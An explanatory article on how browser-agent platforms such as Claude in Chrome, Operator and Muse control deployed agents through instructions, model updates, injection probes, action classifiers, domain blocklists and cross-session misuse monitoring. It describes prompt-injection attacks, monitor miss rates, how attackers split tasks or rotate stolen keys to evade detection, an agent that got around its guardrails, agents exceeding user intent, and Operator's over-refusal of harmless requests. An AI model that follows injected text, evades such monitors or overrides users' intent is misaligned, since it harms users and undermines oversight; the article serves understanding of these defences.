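# How AI agent platforms monitor, restrict and update agents already in use

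## What can a platform change in an agent that people are already using?

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, for example to book a table or clear out an inbox. Its platform is the company that runs it and can change it after release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Perplexity. The model and much of the software around it usually run on the platform's own servers, so the platform can change the agent's behaviour for every user at once, even months after release, without users having to do anything.

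Web services have worked like this for decades, but a browser agent acts on other companies' websites with the user's logins and sometimes the user's money. When a platform edits its agent, it changes what the agent does in the user's shopping, bank and email accounts.

Three other parties have a say in what the agent does. The user sets the task and approves or refuses particular steps. In a company or school, an administrator sets the rules for members' agents. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes controls that let an administrator allow or block a single site and set separate rules for uploads and downloads on that site. The third party is the website owner, who may never have agreed to deal with an agent. A site can block an agent deliberately or by accident, and in both cases the user sees an assistant that can't finish the job. Engadget's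 *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Amazon deliberately blocks Meta's shopping agent, while Walmart, a Meta retail partner, has blocked it by accident with its ordinary tests for telling people from bots.

### The main products

OpenAI released Operator, its first browser agent, as a research preview on 23 January 2025. That July it built Operator's functions into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, and kept the standalone version running for a few more weeks, according to release notes from OpenAI (2025). ChatGPT agent has since been discontinued too, and its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to ChatGPT Work and a browser that runs in OpenAI's cloud. Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension to Google's browser, in August 2025 and released it to every paid plan in August 2026 as Claude in Chrome, according to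 Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. ChatGPT Atlas, a complete browser with ChatGPT inside, lasted less than ten months, from its Mac release on 21 October 2025 to its end on 9 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Its functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026). Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own browser, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced always-on agents called Dots on 29 September in *Introducing dots*. Muse, Dots and Claude in Chrome are all still available in December 2026. OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, as announced in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

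The word "operator" has other meanings in this field. Anthropic uses it for a business that builds its own product on Claude. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's guide to letting its agent through a firewall, "website operators" are the people who run websites. The capitalized "Operator" refers only to OpenAI's January 2025 product.

### The loop

Every browser agent repeats a short cycle. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, by the developer sshh12 (2026), gives the most detailed public account of such a cycle. It is based on a reading of the extension's source code in March 2026, before the general release. Anthropic has since changed parts of the extension, but the outline is typical. For example, a user might open the side panel and ask the agent to move a dentist's appointment to Friday.

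1. The extension takes the request and joins it to a set of written instructions that it loads from Anthropic's server. It adds the addresses and titles of the open tabs, and any extra instructions that exist for the website in question.
2. The model receives the page in one of several forms: a screenshot, the plain text, or a structured list of the buttons, links and fields, each with a reference number.
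3. The model, on Anthropic's servers, returns an action. It might be a click at certain coordinates, some text to type or a new address to open.
4. The extension checks permission. It looks up whether the user has allowed this kind of action on this site, and asks if not. Before opening a new address it also queries Anthropic's server, which returns a category for the domain.
5. The extension carries out the action in the user's own Chrome, through an interface that Chrome provides for developers. Just before a click or keystroke it confirms that the tab is still on the same domain, in case the page has switched to another site in the meantime.
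6. The result goes back to the model, often as a fresh screenshot, and the cycle runs again until the model returns an answer with no action in it.

A simple errand can take dozens of turns. The model has to request each action, including reading a page, so even looking at a dentist's calendar goes through the permission check.

### What can go wrong

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, groups the dangers by whether they start with a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a hostile website.

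OpenAI trained Operator's model to refuse harmful requests. In an internal test of requests such as buying illegal goods, it refused 97% of the tasks. The training also made it refuse many harmless requests. On a standard test of such requests, Operator answered 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it is built on. OpenAI wrote that it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious.

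An agent can make harmful mistakes even when nobody intends harm. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent stop and ask the user before steps such as sending a message or buying something. It estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%.

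Hostile websites are the danger specific to agents. They usually attack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to some emails, one of which contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the attacker's text as input and cannot reliably distinguish which it should obey.

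OpenAI tried 31 such attacks on Operator. Without defences, the model fell for 62% of them. That dropped to 47% with protective instructions alone and to 23% with the final trained model. These rates are a poor guide to the risk in everyday browsing, because OpenAI had picked attacks that had worked on earlier versions, and on manual review it judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. They are more useful for comparing defences. Rewriting the instructions helped somewhat, but the final model did much better.

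### What the platform can alter

The written instructions are the easiest part of the loop to edit. They are plain text on a server, and the extension loads them in step 1, so Anthropic can reword them without retraining a model or publishing a new version of the extension. The extension loads instructions for particular websites at the same step, but only when the agent is on that site. A platform can therefore change how its agent behaves on one airline's website and nowhere else, and most users would have no reason to notice.

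Replacing the model is a much bigger intervention. Platforms save successive versions of a model's trained weights, known as checkpoints, and can swap the one used in step 3 for another. The extension that sshh12 examined called a checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights stayed on Anthropic's machines. A new checkpoint can change all of the agent's behavior at once, including what it refuses, how often it makes mistakes and which attacks work on it. Replacing the model is therefore the most thorough remedy, but its side effects are also the hardest to predict.

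Platforms also use monitors, which are separate models or programs that check what the agent reads or is about to do, and can pause it, block it or flag it for review. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's probes scan incoming pages and emails for likely injections. When a probe flags something, the model gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion. A classifier then compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Monitors miss some attacks and block some harmless actions, but a platform can retrain them without changing the agent's own model.

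The domain list is the platform's record of which web domains the agent may not open, or may open only with permission. It applies at step 4. In the extension, Anthropic's server returns a category that determines whether the page opens freely, stays blocked or needs the user's consent each time. OpenAI likewise kept Operator away from sites that could enable activity its policies prohibit.

Platforms can also change an agent's permission rules, as Anthropic did with the general release of Claude in Chrome. In the version that sshh12 read, the agent asked the user by default before acting on a new domain. Anthropic then made automatic approval the default for actions that its classifier rates as safe. Users can switch back in the settings, but only if they know about the change. Platforms can tighten the rules too. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator's "watch mode" paused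 the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

Finally, a platform can suspend a user's account. The extension normally has to sign in to Anthropic as a particular user before it can call the model, so a suspension stops the whole loop. For Operator, OpenAI planned to combine automated and human review of how people used the agent, and to act against those who broke its policies. A platform can also withdraw the product from everyone. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* warned that Atlas might not open after the closing date, although it was an application on the user's own Mac.

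Several of these controls can look the same to the user. If an agent declines to make a bank transfer, the cause could be the model's training, a line in its instructions, a monitor, an entry on the domain list, the administrator or the bank. For example, OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions on any site.

### Which parts run where

How much control a platform has over an agent depends on where each part of the agent's loop runs. An extension divides the work between the user's computer and the platform. An agent like Muse runs entirely in the cloud. An open-weight agent, whose model weights anyone can download, can run entirely on the user's own hardware.

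| Part of the loop | Claude in Chrome | Muse | Open-weight agent on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's servers | Meta's cloud | User's computer |
| General instructions | Text from Anthropic's server | Meta's cloud | A file the user can edit |
| Browser and logins | User's own Chrome | A separate cloud machine for each user | User's computer |
| Permission check | The extension, with a domain lookup at Anthropic | A second agent on the same cloud machine | Whatever the user sets up |
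| Account with the platform | Yes | Yes | None needed |

The extension clicks on the user's machine, following choices made on Anthropic's machines. The user doesn't fully control the extension either, because Chrome updates extensions automatically.

The platform hosts every step a cloud agent takes, so the agent keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine for each person, which holds the agent, its browser and the person's data and credentials. It also describes a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. In the week of the launch, Meta employees testing Muse reported serious flaws, including an agent that got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse'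 that can access other apps* (2026). OpenAI's dots have a similar layout. Each has its own computer, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before they act.

Meta also announced a version of Muse that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta can't access the data. This might not prevent Meta from changing the agent, since it may still be able to supply new versions of the model without being able to read the user's conversations.

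An agent run at home lacks most of these control points because its loop need not contact a platform. Its user has a copy of the weights, so the model's developer can publish a better checkpoint but can't make anyone install it. No company server has to supply the instructions, look up the domains or recognise an account. Website owners can still block the agent. Khaleej Times reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an agent whose program code is open. But if someone runs such a program at home and connects it to a company's hosted model, that company again controls the checkpoint and the account.

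This independence protects the user from unwelcome changes, but it also delays welcome ones. When researchers discover a new injection attack, a platform can retrain a monitor for all its users, whereas someone running an open-weight agent has to hear about the attack, find a fix and install it.

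## How does a platform spot misuse and attacks in live traffic?

A platform monitors live traffic for attacks on users and for misuse by users. Attacks usually come from outsiders through prompt injection. The user can help in these cases, because the platform can pause the agent and ask, for example, whether the user wanted it to forward certain emails. In cases of misuse, the user is the one doing harm, for instance by having the agent flood an online marketplace with spam. Asking this user for confirmation achieves nothing, and a warning might teach them what to avoid next time.

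The difference also affects which checks work. A monitor that compares each action with the user's request can catch an agent forwarding emails to an attacker, because the user never asked for that. It won't stop the spammer's agent, because the spammer did ask for adverts to be posted. For Operator, OpenAI used a screen monitor to watch for hostile websites, and relied on trained refusals and later account reviews to deal with users who broke its policies.

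A stolen account falls between misuse and attack, because the activity looks to the platform like a customer misusing the agent, but the customer is also a victim.

Platforms check traffic when content reaches the agent, when the agent is about to act, and later, when software and staff review an account's past activity.

### Checks on what the agent reads

The first published example is Operator's screen monitor, from January 2025. It watched the same screens as the agent and paused the task when it detected a possible prompt injection. OpenAI tuned it for high recall (the share of real attacks caught), accepting more false alarms as a result. OpenAI then tested it on 77 attacks from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a product. Recall was 99%, and precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) was 90%. The monitor missed one borderline attack, which had not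 worked on Operator. In normal use, it flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

These are good results, but they cover only attacks that OpenAI's testers had thought of. Recall was 79% until one session revealed new attacks and OpenAI updated the monitor, so the 99% probably overstates how well the monitor would catch attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Anthropic's probes in Claude in Chrome trigger a milder response, a warning to the model instead of a pause. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses the same kind of probe. Its warning also tells the model to return to the user's request, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The model still receives the suspect content.

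A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the model only treats a harmless page more cautiously. The drawback is that the decision stays with the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

Checking the input can catch attacks that never lead to a suspicious action. Suppose a travel site hides text telling agents to recommend one hotel above the others. The agent's answer would be skewed, but there would be no strange click or payment for a later check to stop. An input check doesn't help, however, when the page contains nothing hostile, such as when the agent makes its own mistake or the user has bad intentions.

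### Why most alarms are false

Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. The risk of a false alarm adds up over a task because an agent goes through many screens. If a task takes 40 screens and each has an independent 0.34% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false pause is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^40, or about 13%. Real screens aren't independent, since a page that sets off the monitor once will probably do so again at the next screenshot. That would concentrate the false alarms in fewer tasks, with several pauses in each.

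The bigger problem is that attacks are rare. Suppose that one screen in 100,000 contains one. Out of 100,000 screens, the monitor will almost certainly catch the single attack, but it will also flag about 336 harmless screens. Only about 0.3% of its alarms will be real. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of screens with an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
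| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. OpenAI measured its 90% precision on a test set in which attacks were common. If OpenAI had mixed its 77 attacks with the 13,704 harmless screens, the monitor would have caught 76 attacks and raised 46 false alarms, for a precision of 62%. Even that mixture has far more attacks than ordinary browsing is likely to have. The true rate of attacks probably also varies a lot between websites. An inbox, where any stranger can send the agent text, should be riskier than a railway timetable.

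Pausing is a reasonable response to such an unreliable alarm as long as the user is there, because they can look at the screen and continue within seconds. But someone who sees hundreds of false alarms for every real one will learn to click "continue" without looking. And if the agent is working overnight, a pause leaves the job unfinished in the morning.

Blocking outright on a single alarm of this kind is harder to justify, because at the lowest attack rate in the table the platform would block more than 300 harmless screens for each attack it stopped. A second check would help, but even if it removed 95% of the false alarms and kept every real one, only about 6% of the remaining alarms would be real.

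Having people review every alarm is impractical, so software has to narrow the alarms down first. On a platform that runs a million 40-screen tasks a day, the monitor would raise about 134,000 false alarms daily and catch about 400 attacks. To find those attacks, reviewers would have to look through a huge number of innocent people's inboxes and bank pages.

### Checks on what the agent does

The action classifier in Claude in Chrome reviews what the agent is about to do. Anthropic says it uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code. Much more detailed results are available for auto mode, but they come from coding, so they are only a rough guide to how well the classifier works in a browser.

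In Claude Code, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also makes the system miss dangerous actions more often. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

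The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the pages and files that the agent has read, because an attacker's text would arrive in them. If a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but the attempt to send passwords somewhere the user hasn't mentioned is reason enough to block it. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as an order number that the user never gave.

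In the browser version, the check can also see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. This is presumably because a click's coordinates mean little without a picture of the page. But the screenshot might contain the attacker's text, so the browser version may lose some of the protection that the coding version gets from leaving such text out.

An action check can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer cluster. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. An input probe would have had nothing to flag, but the classifier is designed to block the deletion because the user hadn't said which job they meant.

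In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. In a browser, a request to "sort out my subscriptions" could lead to the same error, because it might mean cancelling some of them or only listing them.

When the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. Letting the agent try again partly solves the problem of false alarms, since it can usually continue the task after one retry. This matters because about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

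### Are people better at this?

A platform can instead ask the user before each action. For the same article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

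The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people might check a payment from their own bank account more carefully. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, which suggests that they often don't read them closely either.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

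Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safer. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests, and the downloaded program steals the user's data. A check on actions can judge only what the download command appears to do, and the command looks routine and fits what the user asked for.

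Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a more general weakness, which is that checking each step alone can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is emailing someone outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak the customers' data. They argue that a check should consider everything the agent has done so far, although they offer a theoretical framework and no experiments. Anthropic's classifier does this in part, since it receives the earlier requests and actions in the session. But it doesn't receive what the agent read, so it may not know whether the database contained anything confidential, and it can't connect one session with another.

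### Looking across sessions

Some misuse can only be detected by looking at many actions together. A single click on a web page can look the same whether the user is testing their own site or running a click farm, which makes money by faking interest in adverts. If the agent clicks on adverts thousands of times, the user is probably running a click farm.

In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looked for such patterns after it first let Claude operate computers. The method has several steps:

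1. A model summarises each interaction, including any screenshots. It notes what the user wanted and what happened as a result, and reduces what may be the length of a book to a few hundred words or so.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing. The report cites particular interactions as evidence.
3. The model assigns the activity to a level of harm, which determines whether a person should look at it.
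4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
5. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The random sample is a useful precaution because a model could pick out a few suspicious moments from an otherwise innocent account. The method also deals with much of the problem of rare attacks, because reviewers start with one report on an account instead of hundreds of separate alarms. They also open fewer private conversations.

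Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original interactions and found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues also called the reports on whole accounts "highly reliable", but published no accuracy figures for them.

Because the model is instructed to flag anything clearly harmful, it can find problems that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. However, a user might try to fool the summariser by including text meant for it, just as a web page fools an agent. The team kept the exact instructions secret to make this harder.

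At that point, the worst misuse the team had found outside testing was a limited amount of advertising spam. Anthropic has found much more since, and banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It credits the bans to a combination of automated safeguards and human investigators. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also uses both, and focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on single exchanges.

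### How long detection takes

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse in the platforms' threat reports. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself.

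Anthropic eventually detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human could do. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It didn't publish when the group had started using Claude for the attack, so the time from first misuse to detection is unknown.

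Attackers can use stolen accounts for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a kind of password that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners.

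Compromised accounts are difficult to handle because much of their activity may be legitimate. Banning the account would stop the thief but also cut off the owner. The platform has to tell their requests apart, which requires some idea of how the owner normally behaves.

Sometimes a platform learns about misuse from outsiders. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user who ran a propaganda operation through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from outside researchers already investigating it.

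Splitting up the work also helps people avoid detection. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software. But Anthropic found its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into smaller pieces across several sessions.

OpenAI has found that users may reveal misuse in the documents they ask ChatGPT to edit. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that used fake identities to spread political content. The network's members asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. They also asked it to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid being caught.

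A platform can't follow an operation that moves elsewhere, though. As OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, the people behind an operation may use different companies' models for different parts of the work. Each company then has only some of the evidence. A ban can also come too late. Anthropic banned a user who had built a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system ran on local computers with another model, so the ban didn't stop it.

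Threat reports contain only the cases that a company caught and chose to publish, so they can show which signals have worked but not what share of misuse goes unnoticed.

### Who keeps the screenshots

This monitoring requires access to what the agent sees. Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and these become part of the conversation. They can include medical results, bank balances and messages from people who have never used Claude. When the agent approves its own actions, Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of the safety check. The help page gives no time limit for that copy. Anthropic advises people not to use the agent on sensitive sites, and to consider a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to sensitive accounts.

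Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, and their responses, for 30 days by default. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced this rule on 9 June 2026. The rule mainly affected businesses that previously had "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the platform doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Nothing changed for people on personal plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. *Covered Models* lists the models under the rule and has included Claude Fable 5.2 since November.

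By default, no one at Anthropic can read the conversations stored under this rule. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The exception for flagged data makes the accuracy of the flags a privacy issue. If most flags are false, as they would be with a monitor like Operator's, most of the conversations opened to review and kept for longer belong to people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's flags may be much more accurate, especially if they combine evidence from many requests, but the company gives no figures in its description of the policy.

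Platforms argue that they need to keep data because some attacks are invisible without it. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets through. Each version may look like an isolated oddity, but together they are obviously an attack. The same goes for espionage campaigns split into innocent-looking tasks, and for thieves who hide their requests among a customer's ordinary ones. The published cases support this argument quite well. They also suggest that keeping data for 30 days isn't excessive, since the activist with the stolen keys operated for about a month.

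Customers with zero retention still have some protection, because the platform can check each request as it comes in. Anthropic, for example, still applies its real-time classifiers and usage rules to these customers. But the platform can't compare their requests over time, which makes it harder to notice that someone has stolen a customer's key. The thief may use the key to attack other organisations, which had no say in the customer's choice of zero retention.

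Both companies are now trying to find patterns without storing the data in the usual way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged in August that OpenAI's existing checks on zero-retention customers examined each interaction separately. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, as described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's developer documentation now lists the system as an option alongside ordinary zero retention.

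When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, outsiders could not verify that it could work without anyone at the company reading the data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for September. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them as US law requires.

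Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the activity records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity and sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff can investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the records. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and, until then, to let eligible customers use its newest models with zero retention.

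This should work well when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen a bank's key. It is less reassuring when the customer is misusing the agent, because the warning goes to the organisation responsible. Anthropic can still block harmful requests as they come in, but its investigators may have less information.

Only organisations can choose these arrangements, even though screenshots from people on personal plans may be just as private. People on personal plans can switch Claude in Chrome to manual approval, which appears to avoid the automated check that may save a screenshot. But then they have to spot dangerous actions themselves, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

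## How is an agent made to behave differently on one website?

A wrong click on a banking page can do far more harm than one on a recipe blog, so platforms give their agents site rules, which change how an agent behaves on one website or on a class of websites, such as email services. Some keep the agent off a site completely, while others only add a few sentences to its instructions.

### The kinds of site rule, from strictest to mildest

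The strictest rule stops the agent from opening the site. In the version of Claude in Chrome that sshh12 examined, the extension replaced a blocked site with its own page, so the agent had nothing to read or click.

A platform can also let the agent open a site but make it ask the user first. Google's agent in Chrome does this for sensitive sites, such as those that deal with banking or medical information. The browser checks the address against a fixed list, and the user has to confirm before the agent goes to a site on it (Parker, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, 2025). On some websites, Claude in Chrome needs approval for every action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

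Operator's watch mode required the user to supervise the agent on sites such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused until they came back. OpenAI was worried that Operator might accidentally share sensitive information from someone's inbox. A watching user might notice the agent pasting the wrong paragraph into a reply, even if each click looks routine. But software can't detect whether a user who is present is paying attention. OpenAI estimated how much its confirmation requests reduced the risk of mistakes, but gave no separate figure for watch mode. The rule is also unsuitable for an agent that is meant to work while its user is asleep.

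Some rules restrict a single ability. With OpenAI's enterprise controls, an administrator can let an agent read a supplier's website and download invoices but not upload files. The administrator can also restrict access to Chrome's developer interface, which gives an agent deeper control over the browser. Even on sites where the user has chosen to always allow actions, Claude in Chrome still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or authorises another service to use an account.

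The mildest method is to use site-specific instructions, text added to the model's input only when the agent is on a given website. Claude's extension supports them under the name "domain-specific skills", which suggests that they mainly help the agent find its way around a site. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) reports that agents working from screenshots often choose the wrong day in online calendars, where each date may be only 24 pixels wide. An instruction for an airline's website could tell the agent to type the date instead. Instructions could also make the agent more cautious, for example by telling it to check with the user before changing a passenger's name.

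### Why it matters whether code enforces a rule

When code enforces a site rule, a program checks the address against a list and blocks the action, regardless of what the model proposed. A written instruction is only one part of the model's input. The model usually follows it, but a hostile page can sometimes cause the model to ignore it. This happened in nearly half of OpenAI's test attacks on Operator when instructions were the only defence.

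Training works better than instructions, but it also leaves gaps. In a test that OpenAI generated, Operator refused 94% of banking transactions and other high-risk tasks. In another test, of 607 tasks involving risky actions such as sending an email, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If real requests resembled the first test, about six in every 100 prohibited tasks would have gone ahead. A domain blocklist would have stopped every transaction on the bank sites it listed.

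The block would also stop the agent from looking up a branch's opening hours. A trained model can refuse to transfer money and still look them up, which is a good reason to use both methods.

Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, argues that code should set the safety limits because even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and work accounts. Attackers can try repeatedly, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. A simple check in code gives the same answer every time. Vardanyan has a commercial interest in this approach, but the calculation applies to any agent.

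Many real safeguards mix the two. Claude's action classifier is a model and can misjudge an action, but the software around it enforces its decisions, so the agent can't ignore them.

### How Claude in Chrome looks up a site

What Claude's extension does with a new address depends on the category that Anthropic's server returns for the domain. sshh12 found the following categories in version 1.0.56, in March 2026:

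| Category returned | What the extension does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Applies no special restriction, so the user's ordinary permissions decide |
| 1 or 2 | Blocks the site |
| 3 | Asks every time, without offering an "always allow" option |
| Blocked by organisation | Blocks the site because the user's administrator has restricted it |

Categories 1 and 2 have the same effect in the extension, so the difference may be in Anthropic's reasons for blocking a site. The list is on Anthropic's server, so someone who reads the extension's code can learn what each category does, but not which websites are in it. Anthropic can also move a website to another category without updating the extension.

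The extension keeps each answer for five minutes so that it doesn't have to look up the domain again for every page, such as when an agent compares prices across a shop's site. It therefore needs at most about 12 lookups an hour for each domain. However, a change may take up to five minutes to affect someone who is already using the site. If Anthropic blocks a domain at noon and the extension last looked it up at 11:58, the agent can carry on there until 12:03.

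The extension adds site-specific instructions to the model's input regardless of the site's category. The model may therefore have instructions to act differently even on a website in the unrestricted category.

Some of these details may have changed, because the extension had reached version 1.0.105 by 4 November 2026, according to Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report*. Anthropic's help pages still describe a similar system. *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that one of the extension's permissions lets Claude intervene on a "high-risk website", and the guide for administrators mentions "default blocked categories".

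### How OpenAI looks up a site

OpenAI's tools also check with a central service whether they may open a website. OpenAI's help pages mention a global blocklist but don't explain how the check works. The most detailed account is an October 2026 article in Search Engine Journal, whose author was advising a large publisher that OpenAI's agents had apparently blocked by mistake. The article draws on network traffic, tests of OpenAI's products and messages from its support staff.

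According to the article, when the service returns a block, the user's software saves that answer for 24 hours, whereas Claude's extension keeps an answer for five minutes. If OpenAI removes a mistaken block an hour after someone's software has saved it, that person's agent may keep refusing to open the site for another 23 hours. Saving a block that long makes more sense for dangerous sites, which are unlikely to become safe within a day.

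The block also overrides users' and administrators' settings. In tests, the publisher's site stayed blocked even when the user had set Chrome permissions to "Always allow", and an administrator's allow rule can't reopen a blocked site. According to the error message, "no user permission prompt or Auto-review was attempted", so the user had no chance to approve the visit. The software also instructed the model not to look for another way to load the page.

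When the central service doesn't answer, a system like this must either allow or block the agent's action. OpenAI engineers have said that their site check fails open, meaning it allows the action, when there is a network error, according to Search Engine Journal. During a ten-minute outage, agents might therefore reach some sites they should have avoided. If the check failed closed instead, no agent could browse until the outage ended. Failing open seems reasonable if outages are short and most sites are harmless, especially since the agent's other safeguards keep working.

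OpenAI made the opposite choice for administrators' rules. In August 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can also work in a browser, found that it refused to open any page because it couldn't verify an administrator's policy. The person who started the forum thread *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro* had a personal account with no administrator. The cause on that computer was an old setting that pointed to a missing program file, and deleting the setting fixed the problem. This is the usual drawback of failing closed, or blocking everything when a check fails, because a small local fault can disable the whole browser. Companies may still prefer it, because an agent that ignored their rules during an outage could expose confidential data.

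### Whose rule wins

An organisation's administrator usually has more precise controls than the platform's list provides. In OpenAI's enterprise settings, the administrator first chooses whether agents can open websites by default, then adds exceptions. Each exception applies to an origin, which combines a protocol (such as https), a host (such as example.com) and a port (the number that identifies a service on that host). A rule can also use a pattern to cover several hosts.

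When two of these exceptions apply to the same site, Block overrides Allow for each ability separately. For example, a company might allow uploads to every site under example.com but block them on files.example.com. The agent can't upload to files.example.com, but it can still read the site and download from it if no other rule prevents that.

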